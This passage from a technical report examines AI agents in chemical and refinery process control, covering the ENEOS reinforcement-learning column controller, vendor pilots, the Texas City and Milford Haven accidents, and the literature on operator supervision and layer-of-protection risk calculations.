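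The policy therefore changes gradually. If η is 1 and two actions start with equal ratings, and one then rises 0.5 above the other, its probability increases from 50% to 62%. An agent that always took the highest-rated action would then choose it every time. The gradual change limits the damage from one misleading trial, which helps when each trial requires a long simulation.

The "kernel" part replaces the table that made Q-learning impractical for a column. It estimates the preferences in an unfamiliar state from those in similar states the agent has already visited. The "factorial" part divides the policy by actuator. If each valve has five possible moves, ten valves have nearly 10 million combinations, but keeping separate preferences for each valve takes only 50 entries per state. With two valves the reduction is small, from 25 entries to 10, so the Yokkaichi column hardly tests this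 feature.

Takamitsu Matsubara, who worked on the algorithm at the Nara institute, says in Yokogawa (2023) that the design of the reward function is the key to reinforcement learning. The companies have not published theirs. A simple reward for this task might be

r = −(L − L₀)² − b·S

where L is the liquid level in per cent, L₀ its target, S the steam flow in tonnes an hour, and b the weight given to steam. With b = 2, saving 2 tonnes an hour is worth a level error of up to 2 percentage points. A larger b saves more steam and lets the level wander further, so whoever sets b decides how the column will run.

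### From the simulator to the valves

Yokogawa first built a simulator of the column from its design information and, according to Sakura, from plant data. The agent did all its early learning in the simulator. Engineers compared its choices with past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions were satisfactory. If the engineers could not explain the agent's behaviour, or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training the agent.

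Past records can reveal a strange choice by the agent but not its consequences, because the real column responded to what the operator did instead. The next stage partly solved this problem by having the agent recommend valve settings for six months, while operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At the operators' old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, this would produce about 17,500 recommendations. Neither company has released the share that operators rejected, which would be excellent evidence of how good the agent was before it had control.

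The agent started to move the valves itself only after this. According to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits restricted its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off.

An agent usually adjusts setpoints, so a working control loop remains when it stops. At Yokkaichi, the agent sets the valve positions directly, and there was no successful automatic controller to fall back on. To return to normal DCS operation, a person has to resume adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, possibly after months without practice. This is tolerable on a column that people ran by hand at that pace for years, but it would be a poor design for a unit that needs a correction within seconds.

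### The record since 2022

The agent first controlled the column continuously from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reported no manual takeover and no off-specification product during those 35 days (840 hours). Yokogawa makes a slightly weaker claim, that the test required "basically, no human intervention".

According to the staff interview, operators phoned one of the plant's staff several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody took over, so they were evidently told to leave it running. The staff describe the calls as early nervousness that later disappeared, and that may be all they were. But an operator who has to phone for permission is not really free to stop the AI, and the aim of completing a continuous run gives everyone a reason to wait. A count of takeovers would not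 include any time an operator wanted to intervene and was talked out of it.

After a maintenance shutdown, the agent resumed work and ran for most of the following year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the seasons and the feed composition changed daily. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

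The record may cover more than one model. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. In the later interview article, Yokogawa says that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the engineers improved a model that would have worked anyway, or if the first statement refers to a different change. A policy that works unchanged after a plant modification is much stronger evidence of robustness than one that engineers have just revised.

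The staff also report that the agent keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they would like to reach about 2%. They have been building a new model for this purpose and can return to the current one if it fails. This is an advantage of a frozen policy, since the old version will behave exactly as before. They would also like to use FKDPP in the polymerisation plant downstream, which they expect to be difficult, but the company's 2026 presentation still concerned one column.

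### What the steam figure measures

The companies report that the agent cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of the column's steam use, a 40% cut would save 10% of the total. The actual proportion is not public.

The comparison is also between two periods that differed in more than the controller. The plant made modifications during the shutdown. The weather, the feed, the production rate and the supply of waste heat may also have differed, and the announcement contains no mention of adjusting for them. A fairer test would alternate the agent and the operators week by week through a summer and a winter, so that both worked under similar conditions. Operators might object to going back to the old work, but even a few weeks of alternation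 would help.

The figure also doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was necessary. The staff's failed attempts at conventional automation are some evidence that it was, but there is no description of what they tried. The project also included a new simulator and 18 months of engineering work. A conventional controller developed with the same simulator might have achieved some of the savings.

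All of this evidence comes from the companies involved. Control Global labels its account as produced with support from Yokogawa, and the interviews appear on Yokogawa's own website. Before the project, a manager from each company had sat on the committee that wrote the industry ministry's guidelines for evaluating AI reliability in plant safety. The two managers knew what a careful evaluation required, but an outside body could have better judged whether they had met the standard. However, a company has little reason to keep using a bad controller for four years, and continued use is harder to exaggerate than a percentage. That use is good evidence that the agent is useful on this column, but not that rare accidents are sufficiently unlikely.

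### Warnings on a coker

TotalEnergies has published more detail than most companies about its pilot of Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, including a part that did not work. The pilot began in October 2024 on the delayed coker at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. A delayed coker heats heavy residual oil until it cracks into lighter products, leaving solid coke behind in large drums. Honeywell (2025) presented the pilot as a way to help operators make decisions. Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, described four uses of the software to a Honeywell user conference, and none involved it changing a setting.

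The most successful use predicts dips in steam pressure. Steam drives a compressor on the unit, and a dip can trip the compressor, which leads to flaring or a shutdown. With enough warning, operators can cut the steam to less important equipment first. The model gave 10 to 18 minutes more warning than before, and operators had acted on at least two alerts, according to Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026).

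Two alerts in about a year is a small number, and its meaning depends on how many alerts there were in total. The article also says that accuracy increased "by 85%", which probably means it reached 85%. An alarm with that accuracy could still be poor if dips are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 ten-minute intervals come before a dip, and the model is right 85% of the time whether or not a dip is coming. It would catch eight or nine of the dips and raise about 149 false alarms, so only about 5% of its alerts would be real. Operators would soon ignore it. The Port Arthur operators evidently did not, which suggests the real false-alarm rate was much lower, but the article does not give it.

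The improvement came from adding the pressure's volatility, rate of change, acceleration and distance from its threshold to the model's inputs. An engineer could make a crude forecast from the distance and rate of change alone. If the pressure is 1.5 bar above the threshold and falling by 0.1 bar a minute, it will reach the threshold in 15 minutes if the rate stays constant. The machine-learning model should do better, since it can account for a fall that is speeding up or is just noise. It would be worth measuring how much better it does before paying for it.

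The other uses had mixed results. A model that predicted drum levels reached 75% accuracy, but TotalEnergies dropped it because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions the model did not cover. Another model, which predicted when the heater would need spalling (a way of removing coke from its tubes), also reached about 75%, and Klein considered it promising. A rough forecast is more useful for spalling because it follows a cycle of 28 to 30 days and planners can correct the forecast as the date approaches, while an operator has to commit to a drum switch at a particular time.

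The fourth use, which began in January 2026, shows operators what caused an alarm in the past and which response worked best. It covers more than 300 measurements and other points on the coker, and the refinery's experts approved the guidance beforehand. Klein thought it was most valuable for new operators. He had been pessimistic about AI but now saw a place for it on the coker's console, though he warned that it was "not plug-and-play and needs support".

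Honeywell (2026) began selling Operations Assistant in March 2026 and reported that, in pilots with Chevron, TotalEnergies and others, it made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms would have occurred. On the illustrative column, where an operator has 10 minutes between the alarm and the safe operating limit, that would increase the available time to 15 to 20 minutes. However, the average doesn't show how much the warning times varied. If half the warnings came 14 minutes early and half came 1 minute early, the average would be 7.5 minutes, but the 1-minute warnings would be nearly useless.

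### Experion Cognition at Borouge

Experion Cognition, which Honeywell introduced in June 2026, includes Operations Assistant and adds agents that can act. The launch announcement repeats the March figure of 5 to 10 minutes and refers to multiple pilots, so the figure is not a separate result obtained at Borouge, the Abu Dhabi petrochemical company where Honeywell demonstrated the new platform.

Borouge has published much less evidence than its publicity suggests. The company says that a proof of concept in a live production environment indicated the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. These are projections, and Borouge does not say which units took part, how long the test lasted or what the AI was allowed to change. Honeywell quotes Borouge's chief operating officer calling the project the petrochemical industry's first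 AI autonomous operations. The ENEOS agent had by then been running a petrochemical column for four years, so the claim can only be true in a narrower sense, such as the first AI-run control room.

Honeywell's managers have given different accounts of what the software can do on its own. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), which covers a talk by the company's Colin Hams, says that the system can act in a closed loop, for example by replacing a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026) reports that his colleague Graeme Laycock told the same conference that the software makes changes "OK'd by the user", who can also pause it and review its intention before deciding whether to let it act. Each plant can probably choose whether to require approval, which would explain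 the difference. A buyer would need to know which arrangement is the default, and whether a pending action goes ahead if nobody responds.

Replacing a sensor reading with a calculated value can affect the process as much as changing a setpoint. If a calculated temperature is too low, the control loop and alarms respond to the wrong value, just as they would with a biased sensor. A list of permitted setpoint changes would not cover this, so the rules for an agent's write authority should also specify which measurements it may replace, how far the calculated value may differ from other instruments' readings, and how long the replacement may last.

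The language model's role is limited to converting written procedures into automated instructions before they go into service, or questioning an engineer where no written procedure exists. Hams told Control Global that process experts verify every situation before operators can use it, and that the system does not generate responses during operation. One agent looks for faulty sensors, another uses machine learning to detect unusual behaviour across the process, and a third follows fixed rules. Experion Cognition is therefore closer to the executable procedures that plants already use than to the language-model agents in Alhazmi's tests, which chose an action afresh at every decision. Its success would be evidence for this more cautious design, but would not show whether a language model can safely decide what to do during an upset.

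Other early trials provide more evidence for individual components than for the whole platform. ADNOC Gas tried the sensor and anomaly agents in late 2025, with a reported "potential" to reduce unplanned downtime. Chevron has deployed the alarm guidance and seen faster responses, but the report includes no figures. In the presentation, Hams also credited the TotalEnergies alerts with avoiding coker trips, whereas Klein reported only that operators had acted on at least two of the alerts.

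Honeywell promised to make Experion Cognition commercially available in the third quarter of 2026, but it does not appear to have announced the release by early December. Plant Cognition, which Honeywell launched on 26 October, has a similar name but is a separate system that monitors equipment and recommends operating targets. dpa-AFX's *Honeywell Launches Forge Plant Cognition* (2026) describes it as an industrial AI platform. Customers may already have Experion Cognition, but there is no public record of it in routine use.

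### Advice that saved steam

The clearest measured benefit from an advisory system comes from Evonik's COMPAS, which gives advice on separating 1-butene in columns much like the one at Yokkaichi. COMPAS is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Evonik reports that steam consumption per unit of product fell by around 6% in the first applications, and the team expects savings to eventually reach 9% to 18%.

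Operators usually run such columns at a higher purity than required, which uses more steam. COMPAS calculates how far they can reduce that margin under current conditions. This figure also comes from the company itself, and Evonik does not describe the comparison behind it. It is smaller than ENEOS's 40%, but the two percentages have different denominators, so they are not evidence that closed-loop control saves more than advice. Evonik's other project, with Siemens, is still testing how to connect such tools in pilot environments and has no operating results yet.

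| System and site | What it may change without approval | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FKDPP, ENEOS Materials | Two valve positions, within rule-based limits | Routine use since 2022 |
| Operations Assistant, TotalEnergies | Nothing | Pilot since 2024; on sale since March 2026 |
| Experion Cognition, Borouge | Unclear; the platform can replace a faulty sensor reading | Proof of concept; general release unconfirmed |
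| COMPAS, Evonik | Nothing | In use at two sites |
| Ovation agents, power and water plants | Nothing | Early deployments |

Emerson says its Ovation agents run in the background but act only with human approval. That leaves a trained policy with two outputs as the only one of these systems with documented closed-loop authority in routine production.

### Executives and engineers

Company leaders are more optimistic about autonomy than this record supports. Energy and chemical executives in Schneider Electric's survey rated their own companies 3.52 out of 5 on average. If they had ARC's scale in mind, the typical company would be more than halfway from Level 3 to Level 4, where systems act alone in certain situations. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports that 44% of the executives called autonomous operations a critical priority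 for the next decade. In North America, nearly 90% called it a high priority for the next five years.

Schneider Electric sells industrial automation, and senior executives may know their company's plans better than its control rooms. Their answers about obstacles are more informative, because a vendor has less reason to want such answers. Upfront cost was the leading barrier, named by nearly 60% of US executives. Many also mentioned the difficulty of connecting new software to old control systems, and 27% cited resistance to organisational change. Earlier forecasts in this field have also been too optimistic. In a 2021 Yokogawa survey, 42% of respondents expected AI in process optimisation to have a significant impact on industrial autonomy within three years.

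Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, has tested AspenTech's commercial AI adviser, AVA, on a couple of the company's advanced controllers. He told Chemical Processing that when Dow's experts asked AVA about a running controller, they learned little more than they could see in their existing monitoring tools. Dow has not given AVA to operators or less experienced support staff because of its current cost.

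AspenTech designed AVA to run simulations because a language model asked to explain a controller would make something up, according to Heiko Claussen, the company's chief AI technologist. If a crude oil unit is processing less than its target of 25,000 barrels a day, AVA copies the controller's current state, simulates changes to each variable, and ranks the results by how close they come to the target. Each recommendation can be traced to a simulation, which makes the arithmetic trustworthy but does not explain why the unit fell short.

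Ashcraft worries most about that missing explanation. A fouled heat exchanger, a partly plugged instrument and a change in feed can all reduce a unit's throughput, and each calls for a different response. An operator who accepts the top-ranked change may restore production for a while but let the fault get worse. Ashcraft thinks AI advisers help newer staff most, since experienced engineers often reach the same conclusion faster without them. But newer staff are also the least able to recognise bad advice. At Port Arthur, experts approve each alarm recommendation in advance, which is reasonable but only covers situations they can foresee.

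Other practitioners doubt that much of the technology is new. Mark Luciw of ARC Advisory Group compared many recent AI announcements to fresh paint on an old car. Jonathan Alexander, who manages manufacturing AI at the chemical company Albemarle, said that vendors have to rebrand existing products as AI to get the money companies have budgeted for it. Alexander still sees benefits in the technology, and Albemarle reports more than $150 million in annual savings from AI and analytics, which include thousands of models that monitor for equipment failures and quality problems.

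Those models use principal component analysis, a statistical technique that long predates the current interest in AI. It reduces many related measurements to a few combined ones, so that a sticking valve or drifting instrument stands out even when each reading looks normal. Albemarle's savings are therefore a good reason to monitor plant data closely, but they do not show that a plant should let software act on what it finds. According to Alexander, newer AI has helped mainly by writing code, which lets small teams build such models in minutes instead of days.

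### What the companies have not published

Public accounts of these systems report savings, hours of operation and satisfied users. They leave out most of what an engineer would need to judge how the agent behaves under abnormal conditions, including how often operators overrode it or switched it off.

Switching an agent off in rough conditions can distort even its reported savings. In an invented example, a column under manual control uses 90 units of steam an hour in calm conditions and 150 in rough ones. If 10% of hours are rough, it averages 96. An agent that performs exactly like the operators but is switched off whenever conditions get rough will average 90. The plant could then report a 6% saving although the agent has improved nothing. Publishing the agent's hours in service, with the reason for each interruption, would expose the error.

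The frequency of rejected actions is just as important. ENEOS's rule-based limits might have stopped the agent daily, once a year or never. If they stopped it daily, the rules were partly responsible for the good record, and the agent might be unsafe with wider limits. If they never stopped it, the record doesn't show whether the limits work. For an advisory system, the equivalent information is the share of recommendations that operators declined and what happened afterwards.

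Near misses would show how close the agent has come to causing harm. On the butadiene column, these might include every time the level left its 5% band, every alarm that followed one of the agent's moves, and every case in which an interlock acted before an operator did. The same counts from the years of manual control would be needed for comparison, because five alarms a year under the agent is an improvement only if there were more under the operators. The DCS normally records alarms and valve movements, so much of this would take little work to compile.

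Companies have understandable reasons to keep such records private, since the records can reveal production rates and invite questions from regulators. They could still publish ratios, such as rejections per thousand proposals, without disclosing how much they produce. They would also need to state which model version each ratio came from. Otherwise, a plant that replaced its agent after a bad month could report the old version's operating hours with the new version's error rate, as if both described the same version.

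## Accident investigations and studies of human supervision

Plants publish little about how their AI agents behave in abnormal conditions, but accident investigators have described in detail how people and automation behaved in such conditions. Although these reports cannot show how reliable an agent would be, they show which facts a control room can lack during an upset, and an agent connected to the same instruments would lack them too.

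### The overfilled column at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a distillation column after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into the 52-metre column for more than three hours, until the liquid overflowed, passed through the relief valves and shot out of a vent stack. The vapour exploded, killing 15 contract workers and injuring 180 others. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the start-up from control-system records, instrument tests and 370 interviews.

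The procedure called for about 2 metres of liquid in the bottom of the column, or 50% on the level transmitter. A controller would then hold that level by sending liquid to storage while the column warmed slowly. The transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom, so nothing measured the level above 2.7 metres.

The night shift filled the column until the transmitter read 99%. One alarm sounded at 72%, but a second, independent alarm set at about 78% failed, and nobody noticed. The crew then paused the start-up, which the procedure did not cover, and left the bottom valve closed. When the feed resumed at 9:51 in the morning, the board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, kept the valve closed because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full.

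| Time | Level reading | Height implied by the reading | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the night shift's filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The reading fell while the column filled because the transmitter measured the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid. Once such a body is fully submerged, its buoyancy depends only on the liquid's density, which drops as the liquid warms. The transmitter was also calibrated for the wrong density. The board operator expected the level to fall during heating, and the second alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm that it had fallen. Nobody could check the level by eye because the sight glass had been too dirty to read for years.

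At 12:41 the pressure reached 2.3 bar because the rising liquid was compressing the nitrogen above it. The crew blamed overheating, vented some gas and reduced the furnace fuel. The board operator also began opening the bottom valve, and liquid started to leave at 12:59. At first this made matters worse, because the hot liquid warmed the incoming feed in a heat exchanger, and the contents of the column heated up quickly and expanded. By the time the column overflowed at 13:14, more liquid was leaving than entering. The explosion followed six minutes later.

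### The missing mass balance

A mass balance would have exposed the false level reading. It adds up the difference between the flows into and out of the column:

accumulation = ∫ (F_in − F_out) dt

At 10:10 the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the column and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was wrong, since probably nothing was leaving, but even at the displayed flows the column would have been gaining about 660 barrels an hour. The level transmitter's whole range covered only about 110 barrels, judging by how fast the column actually filled. The displayed flows would therefore have raised the level through that whole range in ten minutes, yet the reading drifted down for hours.

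A short program could have raised an alarm over this contradiction well before 11:00. It would have needed to allow for some imbalance, because liquid can also go into empty pipes and heat exchangers. The board operator did not know that the night shift had already filled those, so he had a plausible explanation for some of the missing liquid. But they could hold only a limited volume, and the imbalance lasted all morning.

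The control system displayed the two flows on different screens and did not calculate the balance. The procedure did not require the operator to calculate it, and the training did not cover how to do so.

### What a bounded agent could have done

No AI agent took part in the start-up, so the following comparison is an analysis of the accident, not evidence of how AI performs. It assumes an agent that has the board operator's instruments, can read the plant's records, and has authority over the bottom valve, the feed and the furnace.

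| Time | What the agent would have seen | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Before start-up | Initialled instrument checks; a report that the level transmitter needed repair | Refuse to start without recorded test results |
| Night filling | Reading of 99%, with only one of two high-level alarms active | Report the failed alarm, if it knew the alarm's set point |
| 9:51 | Reading of 97% and a closed bottom valve | Put the valve in automatic, or hold the feed and ask about storage |
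| 10:10 | Far more liquid entering than leaving, and an outflow through a closed valve | Stop the feed, if it calculated a mass balance |
| 12:41 | High pressure and a reading of about 80% | Cut the heat, and stop the feed if it doubted the reading |
| 13:14 | A sudden rise in pressure | Stop the feed and the heat, too late to prevent the release |

Following the procedure strictly would probably have prevented the overflow. With the bottom valve in automatic and a target of 50%, the valve would have opened at any higher reading, and the reading was still 78% ten minutes before the column overflowed. The agent would also have stayed within the maximum heating rate of 28 °C an hour, which the crew exceeded by almost half.

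The false reading would have been harmless in that case only because it happened to stay above the target. If the transmitter had shown 45% in a full column, the controller would have closed the valve. An agent that followed the procedure exactly would then have overfilled the column, and its moves would have passed a forward simulation check because the simulation would have started from the same false level.

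The agent would also have relied on plant records that contained errors. Supervisors had signed off instrument checks that technicians never completed. The second alarm's set point did not appear in the procedure, the control data or the training material. BP's operating limits gave no maximum level for the column and still listed the maximum pressure as 70 psi (4.8 bar), although BP had lowered it to 40 psi (2.8 bar) in 2003. The pressure peaked at about 63 psi, so a validator that used the documented limits would have found no violation while all three relief valves were open.

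Operators filled the column beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of its last 19 start-ups, including the final one. They knew that too little liquid could damage the furnace, but nobody had taught them the danger of too much. An agent trained to imitate the 18 start-ups before the explosion would have learned to overfill the column too, and its training data would have included no case that ended in an explosion.

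BP and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board disagreed about how far departures from procedure explained the accident. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), the company's final report called its staff's failure to follow procedures a critical factor. The Board replied that these departures were established practice, that managers had left the procedure out of date, and that nobody had investigated the earlier abnormal start-ups. Both accounts can be true, and an agent that never departs from procedure addresses BP's point but does not fix the broken instruments or wrong limits. The column also had no automatic shutdown on high level. A trip with its own working sensor would have stopped the feed even if the operator or an agent had misjudged the level.

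### Alarm overload at Milford Haven

A similar accident had occurred eleven years earlier, on 24 July 1994, at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. After an upset, liquid flowed into a distillation column for several hours while its outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Liquid eventually reached the flare system, where a pipe failed and released hydrocarbons, which exploded.

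*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found that the operators' screens gave no overview of the process and that too many alarms made their response less effective. The operators also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The regulator recommended overview screens with mass balances and an automatic device to stop the feed before a column overfills. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the regulator addressed these lessons to the whole British refining industry, including BP.

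An operator who needs 30 seconds to read an alarm and decide whether it matters can assess 20 alarms in ten minutes. If an alarm arrives every ten seconds, 60 arrive in that time and the operator doesn't get to 40 of them. Software can read all 60 at once and group those with a common cause, so this is a good use for an agent.

Grouping alarms does not correct a false valve position signal, though. An agent that trusted the signal at Milford Haven could have replaced a confusing flood of alarms with one clear but wrong explanation. Its summary would have needed to include the evidence against that explanation, such as a valve that was signalled as open but passed no liquid. An agent's messages and approval requests also take the operator's attention away from the alarms, so it should make fewer requests during an alarm flood.

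### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argues that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. After long periods without practice, the operator has to take over when something is already wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual.

Operators lose manual skill first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After months of watching an automatic system, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. If the operator then takes over during a fault, it is hard to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from the operator's corrections.

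A supervising operator also lacks knowledge of the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. On the illustrative column, the operator has ten minutes between an alarm and the safe operating limit. An operator who has not been following the column could cut the steam in that time, but could not be expected to work out the column's full state and then judge an agent's diagnosis.

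Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a rarely changing display for more than about half an hour, so operators cannot be relied on to watch continuously. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the controller reaches the limit of its range. If a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, the person cannot check in real time whether each one is right. Bainbridge concludes that the operator can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

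The paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, and it does not measure how quickly operators' skills fade in a modern control room. Its reasoning still applies to AI agents, and in one respect more strongly, because an operator can learn how a conventional controller normally responds, while a language model may respond differently to the same situation on another day.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice. Texas City had neither simulators for this unit nor a regular programme of emergency drills, and BP had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight. But Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea about automation to training, procedures and design, which can also add to the problems they are meant to solve. A plant that responds to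 every agent failure with another approval step could easily add to its problems in the same way.

### Experiments with decision support

Two recent experiments tested AI support on a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the first, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people worked either with or without an AI system that detected deviations and recommended procedures with specific values. Abbas and colleagues report lower perceived workload and better situational awareness among those who had the system, in the scenarios they tested.

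Part of the system chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a,h)·P(h | evidence)

Here P is the probability of each possible cause h given the evidence, and U is a score for how well action a would work if h were the cause. In a hypothetical example, a tank's pressure reading is low, with a 70% chance that the nitrogen supply has failed and a 30% chance that the gauge is wrong. Switching to the backup supply scores 90 if the supply has failed and 40 if the gauge is wrong, so its expected utility is 75. Doing nothing scores 0 and 100 respectively, so its expected utility is 30.

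The system would recommend the backup supply until the probability of a failed supply dropped below 40%. An operator who sees only the recommendation does not know that there is a 30% chance the gauge is faulty. Showing that probability and suggesting a second pressure reading would help the operator check whether the gauge is faulty.

The second experiment separates the effect of AI from that of other improvements. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 participants into four groups of 23. The first group had unfiltered alarms, and the second had rationalised alarms. The third had rationalised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and the AI. Comparing the last two groups is right for a plant deciding whether to buy an agent, because it shows what the AI adds to a control room that already has good alarms and procedures.

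Two of the three scenarios required an action at the tank. In one, automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to operate the nitrogen valve by hand. In the other, the participant had to switch to a slow backup supply. The hardest scenario combined a cooling failure with a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep the reactor running for 18 minutes without overheating.

This is a useful test of takeover, but the task is easier than the one Bainbridge describes. In the two tank scenarios, the fault began 60 seconds after the start, so participants had no time to lose attention or skill. They were mostly chemical engineering students, with a mean age of 25. A test of an autonomous unit would need experienced operators and faults that occur after hours or weeks of uneventful supervision.

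The size of the groups also limits what the experiment can detect. If about half of each group succeeded, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 29 percentage points. The experiment could therefore easily fail to detect an AI that raised the success rate from 50% to 65%, which would be a valuable improvement. Amazu and colleagues also rated performance partly by rank, with the fastest quarter of recoveries "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the rest "poor". Because this scale only compares participants with each other, it can't show whether any of them performed well enough to run a plant.

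They mainly aimed to predict who would respond correctly, using data that a control system already records, such as reaction times, alarm acknowledgements and the screens and procedures a person opens. They found that some measures were predictive. A plant could use the same data to judge whether an operator checked a change before approving it. If an operator approves a change within two seconds without opening the column's screen, the plant has little reason to count the approval as a check.

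Neither experiment was designed to test responses to wrong advice, so neither measures automation bias. This is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking other information, or to assume that all is well because a system gives no warning. The board operator at Texas City made a similar mistake with a conventional alarm. To measure the bias, researchers could make the AI wrong in a small share of cases and compare participants' errors with those of people working without it. They would also need to vary how often the AI was wrong, because people probably check less after a long run of correct advice.

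Decision support has improved operators' performance in some earlier studies and worsened it in others. Abbas and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 32 graduate students diagnosed abnormal conditions in a nuclear plant. With a support system, they made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. An aid is therefore likely to help when it replaces part of the operator's work, but may worsen performance when the operator still has to do that work and check the aid as well.

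### The case for automation

Human operators are also imperfect safeguards. The board operator at Texas City had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, sleeping five to six hours a night, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the crew's judgement. Software does not tire and can calculate a mass balance every minute of a long shift. Bainbridge also cites a preliminary study in which operators of more controllable processes had less stress and a lower workload, whether the control was manual or automatic.

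These are good reasons to automate more of the work, but the automation has to help during upsets. The Board cites research in which workload more than doubled during them. An agent that handles quiet periods and hands back control in an upset lowers the average workload but not the peak, and it raises the peak if the operator also has to work out what the agent has done.

### When human approval is a safeguard

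The operator must have enough time to refuse the agent's plan. Two minutes before the last moment for a safe shutdown, an operator can still order the shutdown but cannot evaluate an unfamiliar recovery plan. The approval screen should therefore show when the decision will become irreversible.

The operator also needs information that the agent did not use. Suppose 5 in every 100 proposals are wrong and the operator independently catches 80% of those, so that only one gets through. If all five result from a false level reading, and the operator relies on the same reading, all five may get through. At Texas City, a second person reviewing the board operator's decisions on the same screen would have seen the same falling level. A mass balance, or a field operator checking a clean sight glass, could have shown that this reading was wrong.

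Workload limits how many requests one person can review. By BP's own assessment, running the board operator's three units in steady state took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, excluding start-ups. That left about 90 minutes, enough for 45 approvals at two minutes each. Agents that requested a change every 15 minutes on each of the three units would make 144 requests in a shift, which would take 4.8 hours to review. The agents would take over some of the operator's routine work, but they would have to save the operator more than three hours to make time for the reviews. It makes more sense to allow small moves within fixed limits and require approval only for changes that are large, unusual or hard to reverse.

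Operators need practice running the unit because those who cannot run it are poorly equipped to reject the agent's plan. Operators at ENEOS kept this skill during the six-month review because they still entered each accepted setting themselves. Once an agent has closed-loop control, the plant has to schedule practice and accept slightly worse performance while operators run the unit.

Finally, an operator who refuses an agent's proposal without knowing what is wrong needs a safe action that works for most causes, such as stopping the feed and the heat. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and manual shutdown only if there are several minutes to work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building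 the process.

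## Risk calculations and functional safety standards

Process engineers decide whether a plant's protection is reliable enough by estimating how often each possible cause of an accident will occur and how often each safeguard against it will fail. They can include an AI agent in this calculation as one more thing that can go wrong.

### From hazards to accident frequencies

A hazard analysis lists the ways in which a unit could injure people or damage the plant or its surroundings. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the most common method, a team goes through the unit section by section, asking what could cause no flow, more flow or reverse flow, and what would happen next. The main standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry is IEC 61511. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, whose podcast explains the standard clause by clause, the analysis must include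 each hazardous event with its causes, likelihood and consequences, in every operating mode, and any further risk reduction the unit needs.

Teams often miss possible causes of an accident. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, recommends drawing a demand tree to find them. The team writes the accident at the top of a page and repeatedly asks how it could happen during start-up, normal running, shutdown and maintenance. The tree leaves out all alarms and trips, which helps the team find causes that nothing protects against.

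Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) then puts numbers on one cause and one accident at a time:

accidents per year = upsets per year × p₁ × p₂ × …

Each p is the probability that one protection layer fails when needed. Multiplying them is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of whatever caused the upset, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) points out.

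Suppose a control fault overpressures the illustrative column 0.1 times a year. A high-pressure trip cuts the steam, and a relief valve opens if the trip fails. If each fails once in 100 demands, the result is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ accidents a year

or one in 100,000 years. AIChE uses the same one-in-100 figure for a relief valve in its book on the method.

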